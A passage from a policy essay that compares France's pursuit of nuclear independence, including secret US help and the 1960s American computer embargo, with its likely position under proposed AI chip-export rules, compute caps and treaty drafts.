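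Later that year the other allies created the Nuclear Planning Group, where ministers discuss NATO's nuclear policy and plans. France did not join. In 2009 President Nicolas Sarkozy took France back into the integrated command, and a French general took charge of one of NATO's two top commands, but France still stayed out of the planning group. Over four decades it had dropped its objection to allied command of conventional forces but not of nuclear weapons, which is good evidence that de Gaulle's successors thought nuclear independence was the essential part of his policy.

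### Help from Washington

France's claim to have produced its weapons independently is weaker. In 1989 the Princeton political scientist Richard Ullman published "The Covert French Connection" in *Foreign Policy*. Drawing on interviews with more than 100 former officials, he argued that the United States had secretly been helping the French nuclear force and that it was a myth that the force was entirely home-grown. American law forbade passing on weapon designs, so some of the help took the form of "negative guidance", in which French scientists described what they were doing or planning and Americans told them whether they were on the right track.

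William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research centre in Washington, later checked Ullman's account against declassified American papers in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, and found it broadly right but its dates too late. Kennedy's and Johnson's officials had opposed such help, and Johnson's government put that policy in writing in 1964, in the years when Washington was also refusing to sell France powerful computers. President Richard Nixon reversed the policy after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970, whereas Ullman's sources had put the start of the help in 1973.

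At first the Americans helped make existing French missiles more reliable and advised on safety. The French said this had saved them time and money, and in the summer of 1973 the defence minister, Robert Galley, also asked for help with multiple warheads, warhead hardening, underground test sites and the trigger of the French warhead. The papers only partly support Ullman on the trigger. They show that Galley asked for negative guidance, but they do not establish when the guidance began, and two years later an American official was telling the French that the law was a barrier.

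The American and French governments responded to Ullman's article within days. The American government denied having broken the law, and said the cooperation began under a 1961 agreement that lapsed in 1966 and resumed in 1972. A Pentagon spokesman said the United States had helped make French missiles more effective and more likely to survive an attack, and that this help included "supporting command and control systems" (Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*). The French defence ministry confirmed it had received technical help, but denied depending on "foreign technologies" and said the help had no effect on "the independence of French decision-making", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989).

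The denial of technological dependence is hard to accept for the early force. The Mirage IV needed 12 American tanker aircraft to get near its targets, and the guidance system of the first land-based missile relied on American patents. France also depended on American intelligence, and its planners did not know where all the Soviet anti-aircraft missile sites were until the United States told them in 1974. Planners also sized the bomber force on the assumption that allies would join an attack. In a note of April 1959, the air force estimated that France would need about 40 bombers to cover two of 20 Soviet cities in a joint attack with the Americans and British, and at least 316 to attack alone. Pelopidas and Philippe conclude from evidence like this that the force was not independent.

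The denial about decisions is better supported. Nothing in Burr's account indicates that the United States had a key, a code or a veto over a French launch. The Pentagon's mention of command and control is the closest evidence of American involvement in launch decisions, but advising on such a system is very different from having a veto over its use.

Help can still give the helper influence over other choices, and Henry Kissinger, who managed the programme for Nixon, wanted that influence. He spoke of using the French to keep Europe from uniting as a bloc against the United States, and wanted to "whet their appetites" with small pieces of information while committing to little. He gained little in the short run. In February 1974, with Galley's requests still pending, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, refused to join the group of oil-importing countries Kissinger was forming.

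France has continued to use American equipment. Its aircraft carrier, which can carry nuclear-armed Rafale fighters, launches them with American-built catapults. The second premise of the inference about AI, that France values its independence from Washington, is therefore narrower than it first seems. By the nuclear standard, France could tolerate American chips in a French AI system and still object strongly to any arrangement that let an American company or official switch the system off. But it is harder in AI to use American technology without giving Americans that control. France owned its American tanker aircraft once it had bought them, whereas a company that provides a model over the internet can withdraw it at any time.

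### The speech at Île Longue

In March 2026, Macron changed the size of France's nuclear force and where it can be deployed, but not who decides whether to use it. He said he was adding warheads because rivals' defences were improving, regional powers were rising, adversaries might act together, and nuclear weapons were spreading. These reasons fit de Gaulle's reasoning, since better defences reduce the damage France can count on doing. In the Ministère des Armées' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, defence minister Catherine Vautrin said that France still sizes its arsenal by the damage it must be able to inflict and does not try to match other countries' forces.

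Macron did not say how many warheads he was adding. In 2020 he had put the total at under 300. He said the total would now be secret "to cut short any speculation", though secrecy seems more likely to encourage it. Secrecy does make an attacker's calculations harder, which is consistent with Gallois's thinking on deterrence.

Forward deterrence, the other main change, starts from the claim that France's vital interests do not stop at its borders. *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen* (Fayet, 2026) traces this claim to a 1972 defence white paper and notes that later French attempts to discuss it with European partners often achieved little. Macron added practical steps. Partners can take part in French nuclear exercises and support French nuclear operations with conventional forces, and France may temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to their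 territory. He said that spreading the aircraft across the continent like an "archipelago" would complicate an adversary's calculations.

He named eight countries: Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark. He left open whether warheads would travel with the aircraft. The French research institute Ifri notes that he did not explicitly mention warheads abroad, and that the French wording implies deployment only in a crisis.

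Macron said explicitly that partners would get no guarantee "in the strict sense of the term". He argued that a rigid guarantee would be unwise because it would lower the threshold for nuclear war and leave adversaries less uncertain. He did not mention an older reason for caution, which is that a French president might not risk Paris for Warsaw, just as an American president might not risk New York for Paris. The newsletter Strategic Simplicity's *Les Défis de la Dimension Européenne* makes a similar point, that France's attachment to autonomy creates difficulties for forward deterrence that American strategists of the early Cold War would recognize. If French aircraft were stationed in Poland during a crisis, an attack there might hit French nuclear forces too, which would somewhat reduce the doubt about France's commitment but not remove it.

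Experts disagree about how much of de Gaulle's doctrine survived the speech. Fried thinks its foundations survived, despite changes in scale, signalling and scope. Finaud, vice-president of a French disarmament group, sees a clear retreat from the doctrine of de Gaulle and Mitterrand and a greater risk that the weapons will be used. Fried has the stronger case on the narrow question of who decides, since Macron ceded none of that power.

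Macron also made a complaint that sounds much like what the French foreign ministry said in 1968. He said Europeans had grown used to having their security depend on "rules made by third parties", sometimes without their knowledge and often at their expense. Other countries, including allies, had negotiated the Cold War arms treaties and then abandoned them without consulting anyone. He wanted new rules that started from European interests.

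### Covering others and keeping control

France set up a separate steering group with each partner. The British one came first, under a declaration that Macron and Prime Minister Keir Starmer signed in July 2025. It met in Paris that December, when British officials watched a French nuclear air exercise that no foreign officials had seen before, according to the Cabinet Office's *New UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Meets to Advance Cooperation Under Northwood Declaration* (2025). The French presidency announced the first Belgian meeting on 1 October 2026 in *La France et la Belgique ont tenu leur première réunion du Groupe* (2026). The Dutch group met later that month, according to The Hague Insider's *First meeting of new Nuclear Steering Group between France and the Netherlands* (2026).

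The terms of the French nuclear deterrence initiative are clearest in the case of Finland, which joined on 14 September 2026, after Norway had done so in May, and brought the number of partners to ten. The Franco-Finnish group first met in Paris on 27 October, according to Élysée's *La France et la Finlande ont tenu leur première réunion du groupe* (2026). Finland gets no collective defence guarantee from France and pays nothing towards the French arsenal. Each partner decides how closely to cooperate. Finland's defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, said that cooperation could include talks on French doctrine, exercises in which Finland observes or supplies conventional forces, and eventually a temporary deployment of French aircraft (Fakti.bg's *Finland joins French nuclear deterrence initiative*).

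Finland could work with both France and the United States on nuclear deterrence. Six days before the Paris meeting, it hosted the senior advisory body to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group in Helsinki (The Brussels Times, *NATO allies chart future of nuclear deterrence in Helsinki meeting*). In early November, President Alexander Stubb said that the form of the cooperation with France was still under discussion and that American nuclear protection also covered Finland (UNN, *Finland has joined the French nuclear deterrence initiative*).

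In the French model, a nuclear-weapon holder extends some protection to non-holders but shares no control with them. NATO's arrangement is looser. An American president has the final say over American bombs, but several European allies keep some of those bombs on their soil, train their own pilots to deliver them, and discuss the plans in the Nuclear Planning Group. France's partners have no equivalent. Each deals with Paris separately, so they have no common body in which to press for a larger say, although they can still talk to one another. Keeping control in Paris also makes it easier for France to argue that the policy respects Article I of the NPT.

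France's partners also differ in rank. Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons, co-chairs the UK-France Nuclear Steering Group with France. In November 2026 the two governments agreed to cooperate on more technical capabilities and to use each other's national trials facilities, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-France Nuclear Steering Group Advances Progress Under Northwood Declaration* (2026). The terms Finland described include no comparable arrangements.

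France is thus asking its neighbours to put some trust in a foreign president's judgment, which de Gaulle declined to do in 1963. But Kennedy's terms would have drawn France's own weapons into a joint force, while Finland has no nuclear weapons to commit and keeps its American protection. Macron's successor, whom French voters will choose in 2027, could change France's terms, because France alone decides them.

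The same model would suit France in AI if it had frontier systems of its own. It could let partners benefit from them while keeping the decisions about their use. If France had to rely on someone else's systems, it would have to treat the supplier's promises, under its own doctrine, as useful but never absolute.

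## The tiers proposed for AI and where each would put France

Whether France will have its own frontier AI systems depends partly on rules that other governments might write. Governments and researchers have proposed rationing four things: the chips that train and run models, access to models that others have trained, the right to train large models, and roles in making the rules. France's place differs for each.

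A uniform limit binds every party in the same way, unlike a two-tier regime such as the NPT. It may still hurt some states more than others, as the 1963 test ban would have hurt France, but it gives no state a right that others lack. Some proposals for AI combine a uniform limit with tiers, for example by letting only two governments enforce a limit that applies to everybody.

### Chips

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Diffusion Rule, as it is usually called, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any user in any country. Officials would weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the buyer had agreed to.

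The US Artificial Intelligence Diffusion rule sorted countries into three groups. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it barred chip exports to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped them for about 120 countries, and exempted 18 allies, including France. The official list of exempt countries, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), also includes Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

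Nuclear status did not visibly affect a country's tier. Of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Britain and France were in the top tier and Russia and China in the bottom one. Germany and Japan, which have renounced nuclear weapons, were in the same tier as France. The Bureau wanted large clusters of chips built in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, and it judged that risk itself.

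The list was also awkward for France because it wants Europe to act together. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were on the list. Poland and Greece, which Macron later named as partners in forward deterrence, were in the capped group.

A capped country could earn a higher allocation by giving assurances to the US government. The supplement has a heading for such countries, but the version of 24 January 2025 lists none. Because this was a regulation and not a treaty, the Bureau could also rewrite the whole list, and the favoured countries had no lasting claim on American supplies. The rule contained a general argument that people around the world would benefit if trustworthy companies abroad could buy chips, but this falls short of the NPT's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology.

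France's place in the top tier lasted four months and never took practical effect. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, and that same month the Trump administration dropped it in favour of narrower controls, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) recounts. The Bureau of Industry and Security told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The United States has since also worked through Pax Silica, a grouping it leads on AI supply chains.

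The Diffusion Rule is the clearest case so far of a government sorting states into AI tiers. France was placed in the top tier but had no control over the rule. A new American administration ended France's status under the rule with an announcement, whereas the other four nuclear-weapon states cannot take away its status under the NPT.

### Finished models

The Diffusion Rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without its maker's help. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the control applied to closed models, whose developers do not release the weights, trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Bureau wanted these weights to leave the United States only under strict security. It saw some risk of theft even when the recipient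 was a trusted company in an allied country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* also took a company's ownership into account. It added a "red flag" to warn American cloud providers about customers who wanted help training a model covered by the weight controls, if the customer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside the favoured list. A French company would not have raised the flag, but the same company would have after a sale to an owner in Warsaw or Abu Dhabi.

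Most users reach a model over the internet and never need its weights. For this kind of access, the proposed tiers tend to sort people and companies instead of states. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) suggest that AI companies check who their customers are before unlocking dangerous abilities. A virologist with a proven need could get a model's help with pathogens, but a new anonymous account could not. The company could cut off anyone who abused this access.

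A French virologist could qualify for this as easily as an American one. But the supplier decides who qualifies, and its government can intervene, as Washington did with a directive on access in June 2026. France cannot win a formal role in such an arrangement, and the supplier owes French users only what their contracts require. To escape this dependence, France would need a comparable model of its own, which raises the question of who may train one.

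### The right to train

Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to treat AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for licences that identified the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. The chips could carry software that estimates their location from signal delays and shuts them down if they turn up in the wrong country.

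The proposal is meant to keep chips and dangerous models from "rogue actors", which the paper defines as terrorist groups and small pariah states. In a table of loose, medium and strict policies, the paper favours leaving weights that could serve as weapons to a "multipolar regime with responsible states", and rejects both sharing them with everyone and letting one state monopolize them.

This lower tier is far smaller than the NPT's. More than 180 parties to that treaty have agreed to go without nuclear weapons, including Canada, Japan and Sweden, which are not regarded as pariahs. Hendrycks and colleagues would exclude only governments that most others already distrust. France would almost certainly count as responsible, but so would Germany, so being a recognized holder would not set France apart.

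The scheme's weakness is that it does not define "responsible". The NPT recognizes a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which anyone can check. Hendrycks and colleagues propose no equivalent test and no body to rule on hard cases, so a state has no procedure for moving up a tier and no protection if its rivals call it a rogue.

Even a responsible state could not safely train any AI it liked. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give one state dominance. It calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rivals' measures would escalate from spying to covert tampering with training runs, then open cyberattacks, and finally missile strikes on data centres or wider hostilities. The paper argues that this standoff largely exists already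 and needs no treaty.

In principle the threat applies to every state, but only a state with strong intelligence services and cyber forces can make it, so capability alone would determine which states were enforcers. The paper deals mostly with the United States and China and leaves open where a middling nuclear power would fit. French nuclear weapons might discourage a missile attack on a French data centre, especially if Paris hinted that it counted the site among its vital interests, but they would do little against a hacker who quietly spoiled a training run.

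At first, holders would owe other countries very little. The authors hope that a calmer period might eventually allow a slow, jointly supervised effort to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual work), with "negotiated benefit-sharing". They don't say who would negotiate, or how the benefits would reach countries that took no part.

They also propose a uniform limit, an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist. This might affect France more than the tiers would. Mistral, the leading French developer, has published the weights of many of its models, which lets customers run them on their own machines. American and Chinese companies would face the same ban, but Mistral would have more to lose because it sells itself partly on openness.

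### One ban and two enforcers

Other researchers would ban everyone from training the most powerful systems. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It drew on principles from both the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical convention is the more natural model for a general ban because it bans chemical weapons for all its members.

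A longer draft came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit every party from training a model with more than 10^24 operations. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. A technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but no state would have a standing right to exceed the training cap.

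The enforcement rules would put countries in different tiers. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its founding members, would set policy, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections. Each of the two could veto the technical body's decisions. Before any training run in the middle band, inspectors representing both countries would have to be on site and approve it in writing. A French company that wanted to train a fairly modest model in France would therefore need permission from both the United States and China.

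French officials objected in 1968 to a world under the "dual control" of Washington and Moscow. This draft would give two powers far more control than the NPT did, since the treaty gave neither superpower a say over what French laboratories could build. The draft's methods for checking how chips are used include remote switches that would let the Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. French leaders would probably find this clause the hardest to accept if they applied the nuclear principle of independence of decision to AI. But the draft would give foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites, which might make military data centres easier to negotiate.

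Scher and colleagues compare their Council to the IAEA's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards. This overstates the similarity, because the IAEA's board has 35 members, including France and many states without nuclear weapons, and no two of them can run it alone.

The paper addresses some of these problems. It says that countries such as the permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests, and it leaves the eventual membership of the agreement's own Council to negotiation. That Council might admit states with significant power or "specific leverage over AI development", but the paper proposes keeping it small because an agreement is easier to change when fewer governments have to consent. Since the Council decides by consensus, both founders would presumably have to accept a third member.

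France could base a claim on power, while the Netherlands could base one on leverage, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nuclear weapons might strengthen a French claim in the bargaining, but the draft doesn't make having them a qualification.

The cap would also affect countries unequally, because it covers only new training. Somewhere between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and companies could keep running any model they had when the agreement took effect. Further training of those models could not exceed 10^23 operations. Countries whose companies had the best models at the start would therefore keep much of their lead, much as the 1963 test ban favoured its sponsors.

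Staying out would be harder for France than it was in 1968, when it refused the NPT with few consequences. Under this draft, only parties could own AI chips in quantity, and they could keep buying and using them under supervision. Sales to anyone else would face a presumption of refusal, and members could impose sanctions on an outsider and go as far as disrupting its AI projects. Council members would pay the regular budget. The draft has no equivalent of the NPT's disarmament article, since no party would have a superintelligence to give up, but the authors intend the restrictions to end once the dangers are under control, which they think could take decades.

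No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. The draft is still useful for testing the inference about France. A French government could accept the cap, which treats France like every other country, but reject the Council, which treats it differently.

### Talks between two powers

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI but have so far created nothing like that Council. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The two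 sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

The United States and China had tried something similar in November 2023, when Biden and Xi started a dialogue on military uses of AI (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2025). *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?*, the study for the French institute Ifri that notes this dialogue, describes a struggle for power over AI that the two countries dominate, while France, Britain, Germany, India, Canada, South Korea and the Gulf states compete for a stake. France shares that second rank with several countries that have no nuclear weapons.

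On these accounts, the dialogue between Washington and Beijing isn't a tiered regime, because it doesn't limit anyone's chips or training. But other states cannot join it, and it has no published criterion for taking part and no stated duty to report to anyone else. If the two ever agreed on a limit for AI, France might have to accept or reject terms it hadn't negotiated, as it did with the NPT.

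France already belongs to one rule-maker, the European Union. It helped write the EU's AI Act as one of 27 members. The Act applies to any company that offers its models in Europe, wherever the company is based.

### One French model and three lines

Several of these schemes set their limits by the amount of computation used in training, and a French model shows how much depends on the number chosen. The usual estimate is:

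training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the model uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Some models use only part of their network for each token, so only the active parameters count.

Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters. The number of tokens is an assumption here. With 20 trillion, the estimate is:

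6 × (49 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 operations

With 40 trillion tokens, the estimate doubles to about 1.2 × 10^25. Both estimates are close to some of the proposed thresholds and far from others.

| Line, in operations | Where it comes from | Tokens needed to reach it | With 20 trillion tokens | With 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 3.4 trillion | Above | Above |
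| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 34 trillion | Below | Above |
| 10^26 | Hypothetical treaty | 340 trillion | Below | Below |

At the lowest threshold, France would be in the same position as everyone else who had trained a large model. Mistral could keep using its existing model but could not train a new one like it. Under the limit on further training, it could train the existing model on about 340 billion more tokens, less than 2% of the smaller token count assumed for the original training.

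The EU's threshold differs in that crossing it brings duties but no privileges. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", so its maker must test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it against theft. Companies therefore have some reason to prefer staying below the threshold.

A treaty could also use training compute to grant states a privileged status. Like the NPT's Article IX, it could set a cutoff date, recognizing as a holder any state whose companies had trained a model above a certain compute threshold by then. If the threshold were 10^25 operations, France's status would depend on whether Mistral had used 20 trillion tokens or 40 trillion. At 10^26, France would be excluded in both cases. To qualify, Mistral would need about 340 trillion tokens for a model of this size, or more than 400 billion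 active parameters with 40 trillion tokens. No treaty has such a threshold, but 10^26 would not be an arbitrary choice, since American officials used it for their controls on model weights.

The date could matter just as much. If Mistral's largest training run grew fourfold each year (another assumption), it would reach 10^26 in about two years starting from the smaller estimate, or about a year and a half starting from the larger one. France would therefore miss a cutoff set after one year but meet one set after three. Had the NPT's cutoff been 1 January 1960 instead of 1967, France would have missed it by six weeks. France therefore has a strong reason to want a part in writing any such rule, even before it knows whether it could qualify as a holder.

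Chip supply would affect how fast Mistral could grow. The Diffusion Rule exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million units of processing performance a year for each recipient, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by the conversion Scher and colleagues use. If those chips ran at 40% of their top speed, they could complete the 20-trillion-token run in about 100 days, but a run of 10^26 operations would take them nearly five years. A chip quota could therefore let a country build models like Mistral's current one and still keep it from becoming a holder.

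A treaty would also have to specify which country a training run counts toward. A French company might train on rented chips in another country, or an American company might train in France. The Diffusion Rule's warning to cloud providers was based on a company's headquarters and ultimate ownership. By that test, Mistral's runs would count as French wherever they took place, unless a foreign company bought Mistral.

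Any fixed computation threshold would also stop matching a given level of ability over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, slightly less than the larger estimate for Mistral Large 4. France could then have a model as capable as those that had qualified other states as holders, yet not qualify itself, much as India has nuclear weapons but is not a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

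## How France responds when refused access

No treaty has put France in the lower tier of an AI regime, so the evidence on how it would react is indirect. The American government has twice denied France computing technology it wanted. In the 1960s it refused to license large computers for the French nuclear weapons programme. In June 2026 it barred foreign nationals, including the French, from using the two newest models from Anthropic, an American AI company.

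### The directive of April 1964

The first refusal was based on a secret White House order, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294. McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, sent it on 20 April 1964 to the secretaries of state, defence and commerce and the heads of the intelligence, space and atomic energy agencies. NSAM 294 committed the United States to opposing any new national nuclear force not assigned to NATO on terms like those Britain had accepted at Nassau and de Gaulle had refused.

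Bundy told the agencies to withhold anything that would help France build nuclear warheads or the means to deliver them. The ban covered equipment sales, joint research and exchanges between companies, whether direct or through third parties. It applied to help that was likely to significantly affect the timing, quality or cost of the French effort, or that would mark out the United States as a major supplier. Bundy tied the ban to "current French policy", so it could be lifted if that policy changed. He did not mention computers, and left the departments of State and Defense to work out which goods to stop.

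The order was aimed more at France's strategic nuclear programme than at France itself. Bundy added that it should not unduly restrict cooperation on non-strategic programmes. Replying to a November 1964 query about pending French orders, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that officials should take "equally great pains" not to deny France things that would not help it towards an independent nuclear force.

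One of the orders was for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium under a 1959 defence agreement. Rusk wanted to approve it quickly, since the amount mattered little to the French programme and a refusal would look like breaking a promise. The other orders were for two computers, which the United States had not promised to supply. Rusk was undecided about whether blocking these sales would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade, and whether allowing them would make Washington look like a partner in the French bomb.

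### The Control Data 6600

The machines in dispute were among the most powerful then on sale. Control Data, a Minnesota company, had just brought out the 6600, which was about three times as fast as the previous record holder, IBM's Stretch. Weapon designers use such machines to calculate how a bomb's materials will behave in tiny time steps. A faster computer lets them reject more bad designs before spending money on a test. The French atomic energy commission, the CEA, took an interest in the new Control Data series and a rival IBM model as soon as the companies announced them in 1964.

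Historians disagree about the date of Washington's refusal. Mounier-Kuhn (2013), in *Les supercalculateurs*, dates the refusal of an export licence to May 1965. Beltran and Griset (2006), in *Les chaotiques débuts de la recherche informatique*, date the refusal of a 6600 to May 1966 and say it embittered relations that de Gaulle's moves against NATO's integrated command had already damaged. A refusal in 1966 could look like punishment for France's leaving the command that March, whereas one in 1965 would follow from NSAM 294 alone. The earlier date is plausible because Rusk was already weighing two computer sales by about the end of 1964, but Washington may also have refused more than once.

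The two governments reached a compromise in October 1966, in letters between US Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler and French Finance Minister Michel Debré. According to Mounier-Kuhn, Washington lifted the embargo for the civilian side of the CEA, which acquired a 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 in 1968, but kept it for the weapons division.

Fowler's argument was legal as well as political. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bars its members from encouraging or taking part in anyone else's nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, and he claimed that exporting advanced computers to French bomb designers could break that rule. Two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, later reviewed the matter for Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* and saw little basis for this reading. Still, an American minister had used a treaty that France had refused to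 sign as a reason to deny it computers.

In these letters, France accepted American machines for civilian work on the understanding that its weapons designers would not use them. Non-nuclear-weapon states get nuclear fuel under the NPT on roughly similar terms. France agreed to this even though it emphasized its independence and had left NATO's integrated command only seven months earlier. The comparison has limits, since France was agreeing to the terms of a sale and not to a permanent legal status, and it kept developing a hydrogen bomb throughout. But the episode counts against the idea that France always refuses technology when accepting it means accepting a restricted status.

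### The Plan Calcul

By the time Debré and Fowler settled, the French government had started to fund a domestic computer industry. A council of ministers launched the Plan Calcul, or "computing plan", in July 1966. Beltran and Griset give the American refusals as one cause and the fate of Bull, the main French computer maker, as another. Bull could not keep up with IBM, and the American company General Electric took control of it in 1964.

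The government put Robert Galley, who later became defence minister, in charge. He came from the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, which made uranium for French bombs. The government also backed a new company, the Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique (CII), formed from smaller French firms, and in January 1967 it founded a research institute, IRIA.

The plan did little to replace the machine that Washington had refused. Mounier-Kuhn describes its goal as a range of medium-sized computers for business. Its planners also listed a large scientific computer, the P4, but he calls the idea very vague. He rates the Iris 80, the most powerful machine CII built, at about the level of IBM's 360/60, far below the 360/91 that the CEA had already bought. One of CII's first products was a design it licensed from a Californian firm.

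The state's first five-year agreement with CII promised several hundred million francs in aid and loans, and government departments also bought many of the machines. Officials had hoped to avoid what the French call an arsenal system, in which the state pays for an industry, directs it and buys what it makes. But according to *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history drawn from the programme's archives, the government ended up doing all three.

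The plan mostly failed as industrial policy. CII never became a serious rival to IBM. In 1975 Giscard's government gave up on a European computer venture with Siemens and Philips and arranged to merge CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was partly American-owned. The research institute eventually did better, though Beltran and Griset write that it was short of money and partners in its early years and that by 1971 staff representatives were asking to join the national research centre instead. Now called Inria, it is still France's main public institute for computer science. Cyclades, a network its researchers built in the 1970s, influenced the design of the internet.

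The embargo blocked sales to one laboratory, but other French customers could buy more or less what they liked, and they kept buying American computers. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large computers of all makes in France in 1969, more than in any other country except the United States. Control Data alone had 32 machines there, seven of them from the 6000 series.

### Did the refusal delay the hydrogen bomb?

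France exploded its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968, eight and a half years after its first atomic test, whereas China had taken less than three years. A shortage of computing power is an obvious possible explanation, since Beltran and Griset connect the American refusals with the enormous calculations the bomb required.

Pierre Billaud, who ran the weapons design centre at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, blamed his own government for France's slow progress on the hydrogen bomb. *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008) says the defence ministry worried about the cost, refused to fund hydrogen research and wanted simpler weapons for its bombers, missiles and submarines. De Gaulle accepted this until 1966. Once ministers made the hydrogen bomb a priority, the designers found the missing idea in less than two years.

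The weapons designers already had powerful American computers, including a Stretch. According to Billaud, the difficulty was that nobody knew how to arrange the weapon so that its fuel would burn, and a better program could not have solved that problem. Michel Carayol, a member of the team, proposed the right design in April 1967, but his colleagues took little notice until September, when a British physicist passed on information that confirmed it. Billaud thought this information saved a month or two. The CEA's civilian 6600 arrived in October, too late to have helped find the design even if the weapons division had been allowed to use it.

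Billaud is not a neutral witness, because he was defending his own and his colleagues' part in the discovery against a scientist who had taken much of the public credit. His account also suggests that computing time was scarce. In June 1965 the head of the fusion branch wanted all the available computing power for a new simulation program. Billaud refused because other projects needed the machines, and eventually removed him. Washington had turned down the export licence only a month earlier, by Mounier-Kuhn's dating. A 6600 would have eased that quarrel, and might have let the team rule out its weaker designs sooner. The embargo may well have delayed the programme somewhat, but it can't account for most of the eight and a half years.

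### Asking again for an American machine

The weapons division kept trying to buy American computers. In 1974 Kissinger told the French that he would look sympathetically on a request for the Control Data 7600, the successor to the 6600. They ordered one through the company's French affiliate, and Control Data applied for an export licence in July 1975.

Officials at three American agencies balked because their only guidance was NSAM 294 and the letters of 1966. IBM was angry too. The government had told it in 1974 not to pursue a similar French order, and now a competitor seemed about to win one. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt report that some officials wanted France to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty or take a more helpful position on civil nuclear exports in return for the licence. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that one computer would secure either. They proposed letting the French choose any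 one large American machine, but Kissinger declined to send the idea to the president.

The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze* (1975) records that Conze, a French official, asked about the 7600 again that November, and also about help with missiles. By the following May, Kissinger had changed his mind and, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, recommended an exception that left the 1964 policy in place. He wrote that the French attached "very great practical and symbolic significance" to the computer. He argued that a refusal would slow French weapons work only somewhat, because the CEA could try to combine several less advanced American machines it already had. He wanted to announce the exception around Giscard's state visit, hoping to get French help with tighter rules on nuclear exports. Ford marked no decision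 on the memorandum.

Ten years after the Plan Calcul began, the laboratory whose needs had helped inspire it was still asking Washington for a computer. The United States also set the terms of its secret help with French missiles. In 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt advised that the United States expose samples of French warhead casings to an American underground nuclear explosion without telling the French, and Kissinger approved.

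### The order of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 Anthropic took its latest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Trump administration issued a directive that week preventing foreign nationals from using them. *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast, says that the government had raised a concern about a potential security issue and that Anthropic did not believe the concern warranted such steps. It does not describe the issue further or give an end date for the restriction.

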